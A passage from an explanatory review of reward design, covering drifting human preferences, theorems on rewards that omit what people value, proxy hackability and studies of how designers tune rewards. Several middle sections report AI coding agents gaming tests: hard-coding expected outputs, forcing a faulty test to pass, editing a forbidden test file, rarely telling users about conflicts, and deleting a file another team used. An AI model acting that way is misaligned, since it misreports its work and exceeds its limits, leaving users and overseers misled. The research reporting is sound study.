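Noise alone could produce figures like these. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even someone whose reward function never changes chooses an option that scores 2 points lower about 12 per cent of the time. But this kind of noise shouldn't depend on the gap between sessions. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a correlation of −0.12). For the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both less stable than the median, a model trained on one session made more errors the further ahead it had to predict. This increase was significant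 for three of the four training sessions. So some people's answers did drift, though the overall trend was weak.

Even when people's answers change in a clear direction, the cause can be uncertain. Keswani and colleagues found that about half their participants, those with the steadier answers, tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. These participants may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a designer should trust their later answers, or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, which would make their earlier answers better. Their choices are consistent with both explanations, and the researchers conclude that designers need to collect people's reasons too. The participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients, so surgeons judging real ones might be more or less steady.

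A change in one person's answer is weak evidence that their judgment has changed. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice on a scale from 0 to 10, typically about three weeks apart. An individual's rating had to change by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from noise. Despite the paper's title, the average rise of 0.44 points wasn't statistically significant, and neither was any change in the weight the researchers gave to criteria such as originality and clarity.

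Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI system to the first ratings and used it to select new ideas, which scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones. But the idea repeated unchanged in both rounds gained more than that, so there was no sign that the tuning had helped.

### Scores that drift within minutes

Some training methods have a person score the agent's behaviour continuously while it learns. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) suspected that people who do this reward an agent for trying things out early on and later expect it to make progress. They examined scores from 50 people who had each watched agents learn three simple games, for five or ten minutes per game. Nearly identical clips from different moments often had very different scores. This inconsistency isn't good evidence that people's expectations changed, since inattention would have a similar effect.

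Their remedy is to compare only scores given close together. Suppose that a score is the sum of what the person thinks of the clip, r, and a general strictness or leniency b that drifts over time. The difference between the scores of clips A and B is then

r(A) − r(B) + b(time of A) − b(time of B)

Within a few seconds b hardly changes, so the last two terms nearly cancel. Ji and Chen took five-second windows of ten consecutive clips and formed 45 preference pairs from each window. They treated two clips as equally good if their scores differed by less than 5 per cent of the scale, and fitted a reward function to the pairs.

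When the evaluators were the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, agents trained on this reward beat agents trained on a direct prediction of the scores in all three games. With all 50 evaluators, the method did slightly worse than direct prediction in one game, a treasure hunt. A version that combined the outputs of all the evaluators' reward models did best throughout, and it beat a reward written by experts in the two harder games.

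Comparing scores given close together in time removes drift in the scoring baseline b, but not a change in the reward r. If someone really prefers exploration in the first minute and progress in the tenth, the data contain both preferences, and the fitted reward mixes them.

Evidence from a much larger group suggests that b can drift substantially while rankings stay the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. They kept only votes on models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. In 2024, though, people who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. The same voters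 became harsher over time, and newcomers started out harsher than earlier newcomers had. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people demanded more or just looked more closely. But the drift was similar across models, and subtracting the drift measured on other pairs removed most of it. A car designer could correct for drift in a similar way by asking passengers to rate the same few recorded trips again every few months.

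### Are most shifts only late discovery?

A designer might hope that nearly all of this is discovery, meaning that the passenger had a stable goal from the start and needed a few weeks to find it. The reward function could then stay as it is. In the bandit model, requests change even though the goal is fixed. The stable rankings on Chatbot Arena and the stable weights in Zhang and colleagues' study also fit this view, though three weeks is a short time for values to change.

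If people discover their preferences through experience, their revisions should get smaller over time, and people who start from different first answers should end up close together. A designer could test this by asking one group of passengers whether they'd give up two minutes to avoid one hard braking event, and a similar group whether they'd give up thirty. Both groups would then ride the same cars for a month and rate the same recorded trips. If their values of w converge, they were probably discovering a preference. If the gap remains, the first question helped to create the preference. Ariely and colleagues found that the influence of their arbitrary numbers did not fade with experience, which is evidence against discovery, at least for the products and simple experiences they tested.

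One passenger's answers may settle simply because she is staying consistent with her first one, so checking that they have settled isn't enough. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier marks. If the passenger's goal changed, her ratings of the recorded trips would settle and later move by more than the usual noise, without her having learned anything new about the rides. The designer could also ask whether she now thinks her old answer was a mistake or was right at the time, although people's accounts of their own past views aren't always reliable.

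The studies of real people described here don't show how common each pattern is over the life of a project. Keswani and colleagues followed their participants for two weeks at most, and Chen and colleagues had over a year of votes but no record of why anyone cast them. Discovery is the best guess for shifts in the first weeks with an unfamiliar machine, when people have the most to learn, but a designer has much less reason to assume it for later shifts.

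## What does optimisation do with what the request left out?

Suppose the passenger always cares about both speed and smoothness, but the designer's reward function counts only speed. How much the omission hurts her depends on how far the training goes.

Score the speed of a ride as x and its smoothness as y, and say the car can gain a point of one only by giving up a point of the other, so that x + y = 10. She wants some of each, and every extra point matters less to her than the one before. Her utility, a number for how good the ride is for her, is

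U = √x + √y

The car starts out slow and smooth, at x = 2. Training then raises x, because nothing else earns reward.

| Speed x (the reward) | Smoothness y | Her utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | **4.47** |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Up to x = 5, the reward and her utility rise together. If the designer asks her during this stretch, she'll say the rides are getting better, and he may well conclude that the reward works. By x = 8, she is no better off than at the start. The last point of speed lowers her utility by 0.84, nearly twice as much as the four points before it combined.

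At x = 2, more speed adds about 0.35 of utility per point, while the lost smoothness takes away about 0.18. At x = 8, the two rates are reversed. If the designer asks her what to improve, she'll say speed at x = 2 and smoothness at x = 8. He could conclude that her goal has changed, but her utility function is the same and only her circumstances are different, because of the training he did.

### A theorem about rewards that omit something

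In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this. In their model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum level. The reward covers only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. A robot changes the world gradually, and in the long run its reward approaches the highest value the resources allow.

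If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, which for smoothness in the example is zero. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the robot could lower it a little further, use the freed resources on a rewarded attribute, and score higher.

That may or may not be a disaster, so the main theorem adds two conditions. For any level of utility u, the possible states that give the person at least u must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. At least one omitted attribute must also have a low enough floor, and how low depends on u. The robot then eventually pushes her utility below u. The argument has four steps:

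1. Consider only the possible states in which the person has at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest reward.
2. From that state, take a little from an omitted attribute and spend it on a rewarded one. The low floor leaves room for this, and the reward goes up.
3. The new state has a higher reward than any state with utility of at least u, so its own utility must be below u.
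4. The robot's reward approaches the highest possible value, which is above the best reward in the set. Sooner or later the robot must therefore leave the set.

With square roots, utility can't fall below 3.16, because smoothness can't go below zero. Suppose instead that smoothness, y, can be negative, with −10 meaning injury, and that utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y). The best split is still x = 5 and y = 5, which gives a utility of almost 0, but x = 20 and y = −10 gives about −22,000.

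Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 on each. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality scores about 7.1 on each and 0 on the other two, for a total of 14.1.

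### When an omission does less harm

The compactness condition holds, for instance, when returns diminish as they do for the passenger. It fails if her utility is x + y. Every split is then worth 10 to her, so a car that maximises only speed does her no harm.

A high floor on y also protects her. If the car's brakes and accelerator can't produce a ride with y below 4, training stops at x = 6, where her utility is 4.45, slightly less than the best split would give her but more than she started with. Any floor above 2 would leave her with a net gain.

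The attributes may not compete at first. A route with less traffic can be both faster and smoother, so a car rewarded only for speed will learn to take it. The attributes start to compete once the car has no more improvements of this kind to make. The theorem doesn't specify how long that takes, and a designer who stops training early may never see the loss.

### Updating the reward during optimisation

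One of two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to make the robot leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. With x + y = 10, this would stop the car from improving at all. It's also generally hard to do, because the robot would have to protect a long list of things that nobody wrote down. Cautious planning, in which an agent avoids situations its reward wasn't written for, has a similar purpose.

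The other remedy is to let the person check the result at regular intervals and either change the reward or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing by itself, since a robot might wreck the smoothness of the ride for a tiny gain in speed before she can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an omitted attribute only as much as it must to increase a rewarded one. They prove that the person should then reward whichever attributes currently give her the most utility per unit of resources. Every increase in that reward also increases her utility, as long as the robot stays close enough to the current state.

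In the example, she rewards speed at x = 2 and stops the car at x = 5, where the two rates are equal. This works only if the car changes slowly compared with how often she checks. If its speed jumps from 2 to 9 between two checks, she is worse off than before. She must also know what matters most to her at each check, and the robot must not interfere with her updates.

The proof assumes a fixed utility function, but each update depends only on what she values most at that moment, so the same routine could follow a goal that really had changed. Few other remedies for an incomplete request could do this.

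### Can a simplified reward be safe?

A designer might hope to avoid the whole problem by choosing carefully what to leave out. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when this is possible. They call a proxy reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks the wrong way round:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′), but J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

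Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen but isn't hackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans all three rooms with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. On average, it is worth 2.7 points to the owner but scores 1.8 on the two-room proxy. A policy that always cleans just the attic and the bedroom is worth 2 and scores 2, so the proxy ranks it higher even though it is worse for the owner.

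Skalse and colleagues proved that if the designer allows every policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same return. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help. For a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but it may not be the one the designer would naturally write. For example, if the bedroom is worth 1.5 and the kitchen 3, a proxy that counts all three rooms equally is hackable, because the kitchen alone is worth more than the attic and bedroom together.

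So a designer can't write a reward for a narrow task and rely on the omissions being harmless. But Skalse and colleagues point out that their definition is very strict, since one wrongly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never reach either policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than some reference policy, such as the one in use before training. The speed reward with a smoothness floor of 4 is not hackable by this definition, because the passenger ends up better off than at the start. It is still hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because going from x = 5 to x = 6 raises the reward and lowers her utility.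 The later definition is more relevant to someone deciding whether to train at all.

### Early experiments with flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested how often flawed rewards led to worse results. They used four simulators: road traffic with some self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They chose a true reward for each, trained agents on a total of nine flawed versions across the four simulators, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks.

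| Flaw in the reward | Example | Cases where the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong measure of the right idea | average speed in place of average commuting time | 3 of 4 |
| Too narrow a scope | speed measured only near a junction | 1 of 1 |

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the networks passed a certain size, so a designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had no warning. In one simulation, cars joined a busy highway from a slip road, and the reward was for high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their car on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. But the average commute also got longer, because the cars on the slip road were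 stuck.

This happened even with proxies that looked reasonable. In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated in the trained agents' runs.

The results also depend on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the insulin case the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which cost more than it saved in emergency visits. A patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer the larger networks.

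### Language models with partial tests

Pan and colleagues' networks learned everything from one number, but a language model has already learned a good deal about what people usually want, so it may care about things that its current reward omits. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model this by assuming that a share λ of the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation and the rest follows the person's real goal. They adapt a 1991 result from economics to prove that such an agent still puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation doesn't cover. If λ is one half and the reward gives speed the same weight as the passenger does, the car maximises √x + ½√y. It ends at x = 8, which is much better for her than x = 10 but no better than the start. The conclusion follows almost directly from assuming that λ is above zero, so the important question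 is how large λ is in real agents.

In programming, people often judge an agent's code by automatic tests that check only part of what they asked for. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system. Each came with a written specification and tests the agents could run. These visible tests checked features one at a time, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

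One agent had to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run. It stored the expected outputs of the test programs in a 2,900-line table, and passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the version with the table because it compared only scores on the visible tests.

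Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Some of this is probably due to a lack of skill. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests of combined features, the gap between visible and hidden test scores fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but grew by 25 points for the compiler. It hardly changed on several other tasks.

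In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical questions, with rewards from a grader that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Three leading models then judged the answers. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they judged overall quality without the criteria.

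What the criteria left out probably explains the result. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted content. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about 1 point, while conciseness fell by 2.9 and factual correctness by 0.85. This closely resembles the trade-off between speed and smoothness. However, the judges were language models, and the link to the criteria is only a correlation.

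With a weak grader, up to three-quarters of newly earned credits went to answers that all three judges said didn't meet the criterion. A stronger grader made far fewer such mistakes, but it couldn't penalise faults that the criteria didn't mention. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. Its revisions preserve the original intention, so the method addresses gaps in the criteria but not changes of goal.

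### Gaps, conflicts and broken instructions

Researchers use "reward hacking" both for filling a gap in the request badly and for breaking a rule. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. As described, the request didn't mention other teams, so this was a gap, like the vase in the robot's path. The designer could add the missing consideration to the reward or change the file permissions. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that the boundary between a flawed reward and a poorly restricted environment is fuzzy.

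When a request leaves something out, a model may behave well for reasons other than good judgement. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models in small grid worlds with safety goals that the visible reward omitted. The models scored well on the visible reward and worse on the hidden goals, and some of the behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task.

Sometimes the request contains two instructions that conflict. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 short programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would count as accepted when all tests passed. Two Claude models never forced the faulty test to pass in 240 runs. The other five did so in 65 to 100 per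 cent of their runs, 467 times in total.

The agent edited the test file, which the instructions plainly prohibited, in only 27 of those runs. In the rest, it changed its own program to satisfy the faulty test. This violated the specification, but the instructions didn't say whether the specification or the tests took priority. When Ozer and Nti added that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs.

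The unclear priority doesn't excuse failing to tell the user about the conflict. The agent noted the conflict in its reasoning in 97 per cent of the 467 runs, but gave the user a clear explanation at the end of only 30 per cent. A user who reads only that all tests passed will think the program does what the specification says. *SpecGuard* (2026) presents a way to catch some conflicts before the agent starts. It translates the description and the tests into formal logic and proves that no program can satisfy both, but the proof is reliable only if the translation is accurate.

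Current models differ widely in how often they take such shortcuts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports how often agents cheat across 25 ordinary scenarios. The rates Faisal gives range from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figures combine tampering with the scorer, self-defeating shortcuts and crossed boundaries, so they don't show how much of the cheating would stop if requests were clearer.

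Some agents cheat even when the request clearly forbids it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) also used programming problems with one faulty test, but it explicitly ordered every agent not to alter the tests or write special cases for them. An honest agent therefore had to accept one failure. Cheating still emerged and spread among the agents. A more complete request would not have stopped them, because it already included the rule they broke.

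## How do experienced designers cope with an unclear goal?

Most people who write reward functions start with a guess, train an agent, watch what it does and then adjust the reward. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 22 had refined their most recent reward function by trial and error. Eighteen had judged it by watching the trained agent, and only two had scored example trajectories. Programs, including language models, can now run this loop, but someone still has to decide what counts as an improvement.

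Trial and error seems a sensible response to an unclear goal, because the designer learns something from each attempt. Booth and colleagues tested how well it works, but they used a task with a completely clear goal so that they could tell a right reward function from a wrong one.

### Thirty experts and one small grid

They used Hungry-Thirsty, the food-and-water grid on which Singh and colleagues had earlier compared reward functions. The agent still can't eat while thirsty, thirst still returns with a probability of 0.1 per step, and the score is still the number of steps without hunger, but each run lasts only 200 steps. A reward function for this task is just four numbers, in this order:

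[hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, thirsty but not hungry, neither]

Written this way, the success measure itself is [0, 0, 1, 1].

The 30 participants came from four US research universities, and 17 were doctoral students. All 30 had researched, used or studied reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and could earn a bonus if their agent finished in the top ten. They knew exactly how Booth and colleagues would score the agents. Every algorithm on offer could learn from the reward function [0, 0, 1, 1], so nobody needed a different one, but 97 per cent of participants added hints. On average, participants tried about four different reward functions.

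A badly trained agent can make a good reward function look wrong, so Booth and colleagues calculated a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward function instead of relying on the participants' agents. They compared each policy's score with that of the policy for [0, 0, 1, 1], and a reward function passed if the scores matched wherever the food and water were. Sixteen of the 30 failed. Twenty-five gave the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

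### Why one expert's agent would never eat

Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and being only hungry is better than being only thirsty. P25 gave these situations rewards of 1.0, −1.0, 0.3 and −0.35, respectively. These ratings seem reasonable, but the best policy under this reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever.

Suppose the food and water are in opposite corners of a four-by-four grid, where walls make the walk nine steps long. After a drink, the agent can stay where it is and earn 0.3 points per step, or it can go and eat:

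| Part of the trip | Steps | Points per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat until thirst returns (on average) | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Thirst returns during a last meal | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| **Whole trip** | **28** | | **2.35** |

Drinking for the same 28 steps earns 8.4 points. The table makes the trip to the food look better than it is, because it assumes that the agent never becomes thirsty on the way. Over nine steps, the agent becomes thirsty 61 per cent of the time.

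A step spent eating earns 0.7 points more than a step spent drinking, but a step on the walk back earns 1.3 points less. P25's order of preference could have worked with other numbers. For example, the reward function [−0.2, 0, −0.1, 1] keeps that order but gives the trip 7.1 points and drinking none. P25 mistakenly rated how good each situation is at a given moment, although training adds up the ratings over every step the agent spends there. About 83 per cent of the participants rated situations this way, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid reward functions.

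Noticing the problem wasn't always enough to avoid it. P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of searching for food. P23's own reward function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], nevertheless included one. By the same arithmetic as in the table, if the food is three steps away, a trip earns 10.85 points and drinking for the same time earns 8, but if the food is nine steps away, a trip earns 13.55 and drinking earns 14. A designer who had only watched agents with food three steps away would have seen nothing wrong. Booth and colleagues see such cases as support for inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer meant.

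These experts had an exact measure of success, which didn't change during the hour. The 53 per cent figure is the error rate of 30 people, many of them students, on one small task with no ambiguity, so it doesn't measure how much harm an ambiguous request does. An unclear goal would presumably add errors of its own, but counting them would require a second group given only a vague request, which this study didn't have. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the measure is often a challenge in itself, and that their method wouldn't readily carry over to tasks for which nobody has such a measure.

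### Rewards that suit only one learner

A designer who adjusts a reward function until one algorithm does well with it may make it suit only that algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. To test for it, they used Q-learning, a simple algorithm, to train ten agents on each of 5,196 reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. They ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again.

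They compared pairs of rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Setting changed | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

A tau of 0.07 means that little more than half of all pairs of reward functions kept their order. With the reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], for example, agents avoided hunger on about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but on fewer than 13,000 at 0.99.

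Some of the discount factor's effect may not be overfitting, because changing the discount factor can change which policy is best. The learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates, can't do that, so the 0.11 in the last row is cleaner evidence of overfitting. Booth and colleagues also compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions the experts had written, and tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

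The experts often discarded a reward function that would have worked better with another algorithm. Twenty-two of them tried several reward functions and submitted one that was correct at least in the easy layouts. For 15 of the 22, an earlier attempt clearly beat the final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of these algorithms avoided hunger on about 138,000 of a million training steps with a reward function that P20 discarded, but on only 1,031 with the one P20 submitted. A submission counted as overfitting if an earlier attempt did better with any one of the three algorithms, so the 15 cases probably vary widely in severity.

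Overfitting a reward function to one learning algorithm could also make a shifting goal harder to handle. If the passenger's wishes change a year later, the designer may retrain the car with a newer algorithm. Even the parts of the reward function that still match the passenger's wishes may then no longer train the car well.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

Designers of self-driving cars have no agreed measure of good driving. Knox and colleagues worked out what designers can check without one, and applied eight checks to the 19 publications described earlier. They examined ten of the publications closely, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them.

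| Problem | How many had it |
|---|---|
| Rewards a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane | 13 of 19 |
| Ranks two trips in the opposite order from nearly everyone | 7 of 9 |
| Accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Contains a loophole that a trained agent found | 1 known case |
| Leaves out something that matters | 10 of 10 |
| Counts the same result twice | not counted |
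| Designers tuned it by trial and error | 8 of 8 |
| Publication omits part of the task description | 9 of 10 |

The totals differ because Knox and colleagues could estimate returns for only nine of the ten, and only eight research teams told them how they designed the reward. Knox and colleagues treat the first five problems as faults and the last three as warnings. Some of the counts depend on judgement, especially the fifth, which relies on their own list of what matters in driving. The third count includes the racing game mentioned earlier.

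The reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, has the second problem. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 points for each kilometre per hour of added speed. It subtracts 2 points if the car ends up entirely in the opposite lane, another 2 if it is entirely on the pavement, and 0.00002 if the car is a total wreck. Knox and colleagues compared three versions of a one-kilometre trip at 60 kilometres per hour:

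- Crash halfway, in the opposite lane: 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501
- Stay parked: 0
- Arrive safely: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003

The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for driving forward a fiftieth of a millimetre. A crash halfway scores far less than a safe arrival, almost entirely because the car never drives the other 500 metres. A crash one metre from the destination would lower the score by only about 3 points. Even a certain crash halfway scores higher than staying parked, so no crash rate is high enough to make this reward function favour leaving the car at home.

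Designers can have a practical reason for such small penalties. An untrained car crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest deciding on the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and gradually raising it to the true value. The temporary penalties help the car learn without changing its final goal.

They also consider trial and error appropriate for tuning hints that are kept separate from the true reward, and for cases where watching the agent changes the designer's understanding of success. That kind of discovery makes goals shift early in a project. A designer who changes a weight after seeing a bad drive might be correcting a mistake, helping a slow learner or responding to a better idea of the goal. Nobody can tell which from the new weight alone, so it makes sense to record the reason for each change.

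### Scoring a reward function against a person's ranking

Knox and colleagues' second check works because practically everyone would rather leave a car parked than have it crash. People don't agree as widely on whether a 20-minute trip with four hard brakings is better than a 25-minute trip with one. The designer has to ask the passenger, and then needs a way to tell how well a reward function fits her answers.

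Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones by their returns, and the coefficient measures the agreement with a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's.

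Their example uses the earlier reward function, which gives 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They add a fourth option, a policy that crashes on one trip in ten, with an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function therefore ranks this policy above staying parked, while a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings match on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

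The one wrong pair is ranked in favour of sending out a car that crashes on every tenth trip, even though the score may look fairly good. The coefficient weights every pair equally, however much is at stake, so a designer should also check which pairs are wrong.

Unlike watching trained agents, calculating the coefficient doesn't require training an agent first. The designer also doesn't need to know the true reward. The coefficient stays the same if the designer doubles every reward or adds potential-based bonuses, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same situation. The person may not need to rank many trajectories. In Hungry-Thirsty, coefficients based on 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with those based on 1,200.

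### Does the score help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose the better of two reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty on behalf of a domain expert. For four choices, each practitioner saw only the reward functions and the expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. For another four they also saw the coefficient, and for another four they saw both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. A choice was correct if agents trained on the chosen reward function were not hungry for longer than agents trained on the other.

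Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked another 11 practitioners to tune eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. All of them saw 15 pairs of video clips, which clip the expert preferred in each pair, and the return their current weights gave each clip. Six of the 11 also saw the coefficient, which was updated after every change to the weights.

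| | 2025: choosing between two reward functions | 2026: tuning eight weights |
|---|---|---|
| Quality without the coefficient | 65% correct choices | 20% successful landings |
| Quality with it | 93% (95% with the plot) | 63% |
| Workload rating without it | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Workload rating with it | 2.0 (1.8 with the plot) | 2.8 |
| Time or effort without it | 11 minutes | 50 rounds of tuning |
| Time or effort with it | 6 minutes (7 with the plot) | 44 rounds |

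The improvements in quality and workload were statistically significant in both studies. The time saved in the first study wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it didn't account for the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories. The second study reported no times in its main results, and 44 rounds is still a lot of tuning.

In the first study, the researchers generated the expert's ranking from the number of steps without hunger rather than asking a person, and they used the same measure to decide which choices were correct. A participant could therefore do well by picking the reward function with the higher coefficient. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward function avoided hunger for only one or two steps out of 200, while those trained on the better one avoided it for about 30 to 50. The study shows that a score based on a reliable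 ranking helps people avoid bad reward functions, but it doesn't show what happens when the stakeholder is unsure how to rank the trajectories. In the second study, one of the researchers judged the clips, but with a settled idea of a good landing.

In the Lunar Lander study, the six designers with the coefficient had success rates of 100, 100, 99, 60, 17 and 0 per cent. Of the five without it, one reached 99 per cent and the others got 0. With so few people, one more result of 99 per cent in the second group would have doubled its average. If the coefficient made no difference to who reached at least 99 per cent, a split at least this favourable to it would still occur by chance about a third of the time. The paper's significance test, which uses the full ranking of the results, gives a probability of 4 per cent. The coefficient probably helped, but there are too few results to tell whether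 the benefit is usually large or small.

A high coefficient didn't guarantee a successful landing either. One designer's weights scored 0.68 and never produced a successful landing, while another's scored 0.62 and always did. The first study is somewhat stronger evidence for its narrower question, because each person worked both with and without the coefficient. But each person made only four choices per condition, so one different choice changes their success rate by 25 percentage points.

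### From scoring weights to fitting them

Because tuning by hand took so long, Muslimani and colleagues also let a computer find the weights. The coefficient itself is unsuitable for this, since it only changes when a pair switches order, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation. For each pair of trajectories A and B the loss is

1 − y × tanh(G(A) − G(B))

where y is 1 if the person preferred A and −1 if she preferred B. On the expert's 148 comparisons, the fitted weights led to successful landings 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for weights fitted with the standard Bradley–Terry loss. That difference wasn't significant. The fitted weights did significantly better than those of the designers who had worked without the coefficient.

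The two losses differ most in how they handle an answer that contradicts the others. Suppose the current weights give trip A 5 points more than trip B, but the passenger chose B. The standard loss pushes the difference in returns towards her answer with a strength of about 0.99, and the new one with about 0.0002. Her answer therefore barely changes the weights under the new loss, which is useful if she misread the question. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, mistaken answers don't change which reward function is best, as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

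But a passenger whose goal has changed will also contradict her earlier answers. If the designer has 140 comparisons from before the change and eight from after it, the new loss may treat the eight as mistakes, and the fitted weights will still reflect her old goal.

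## How can intent be clarified before a reward is written?

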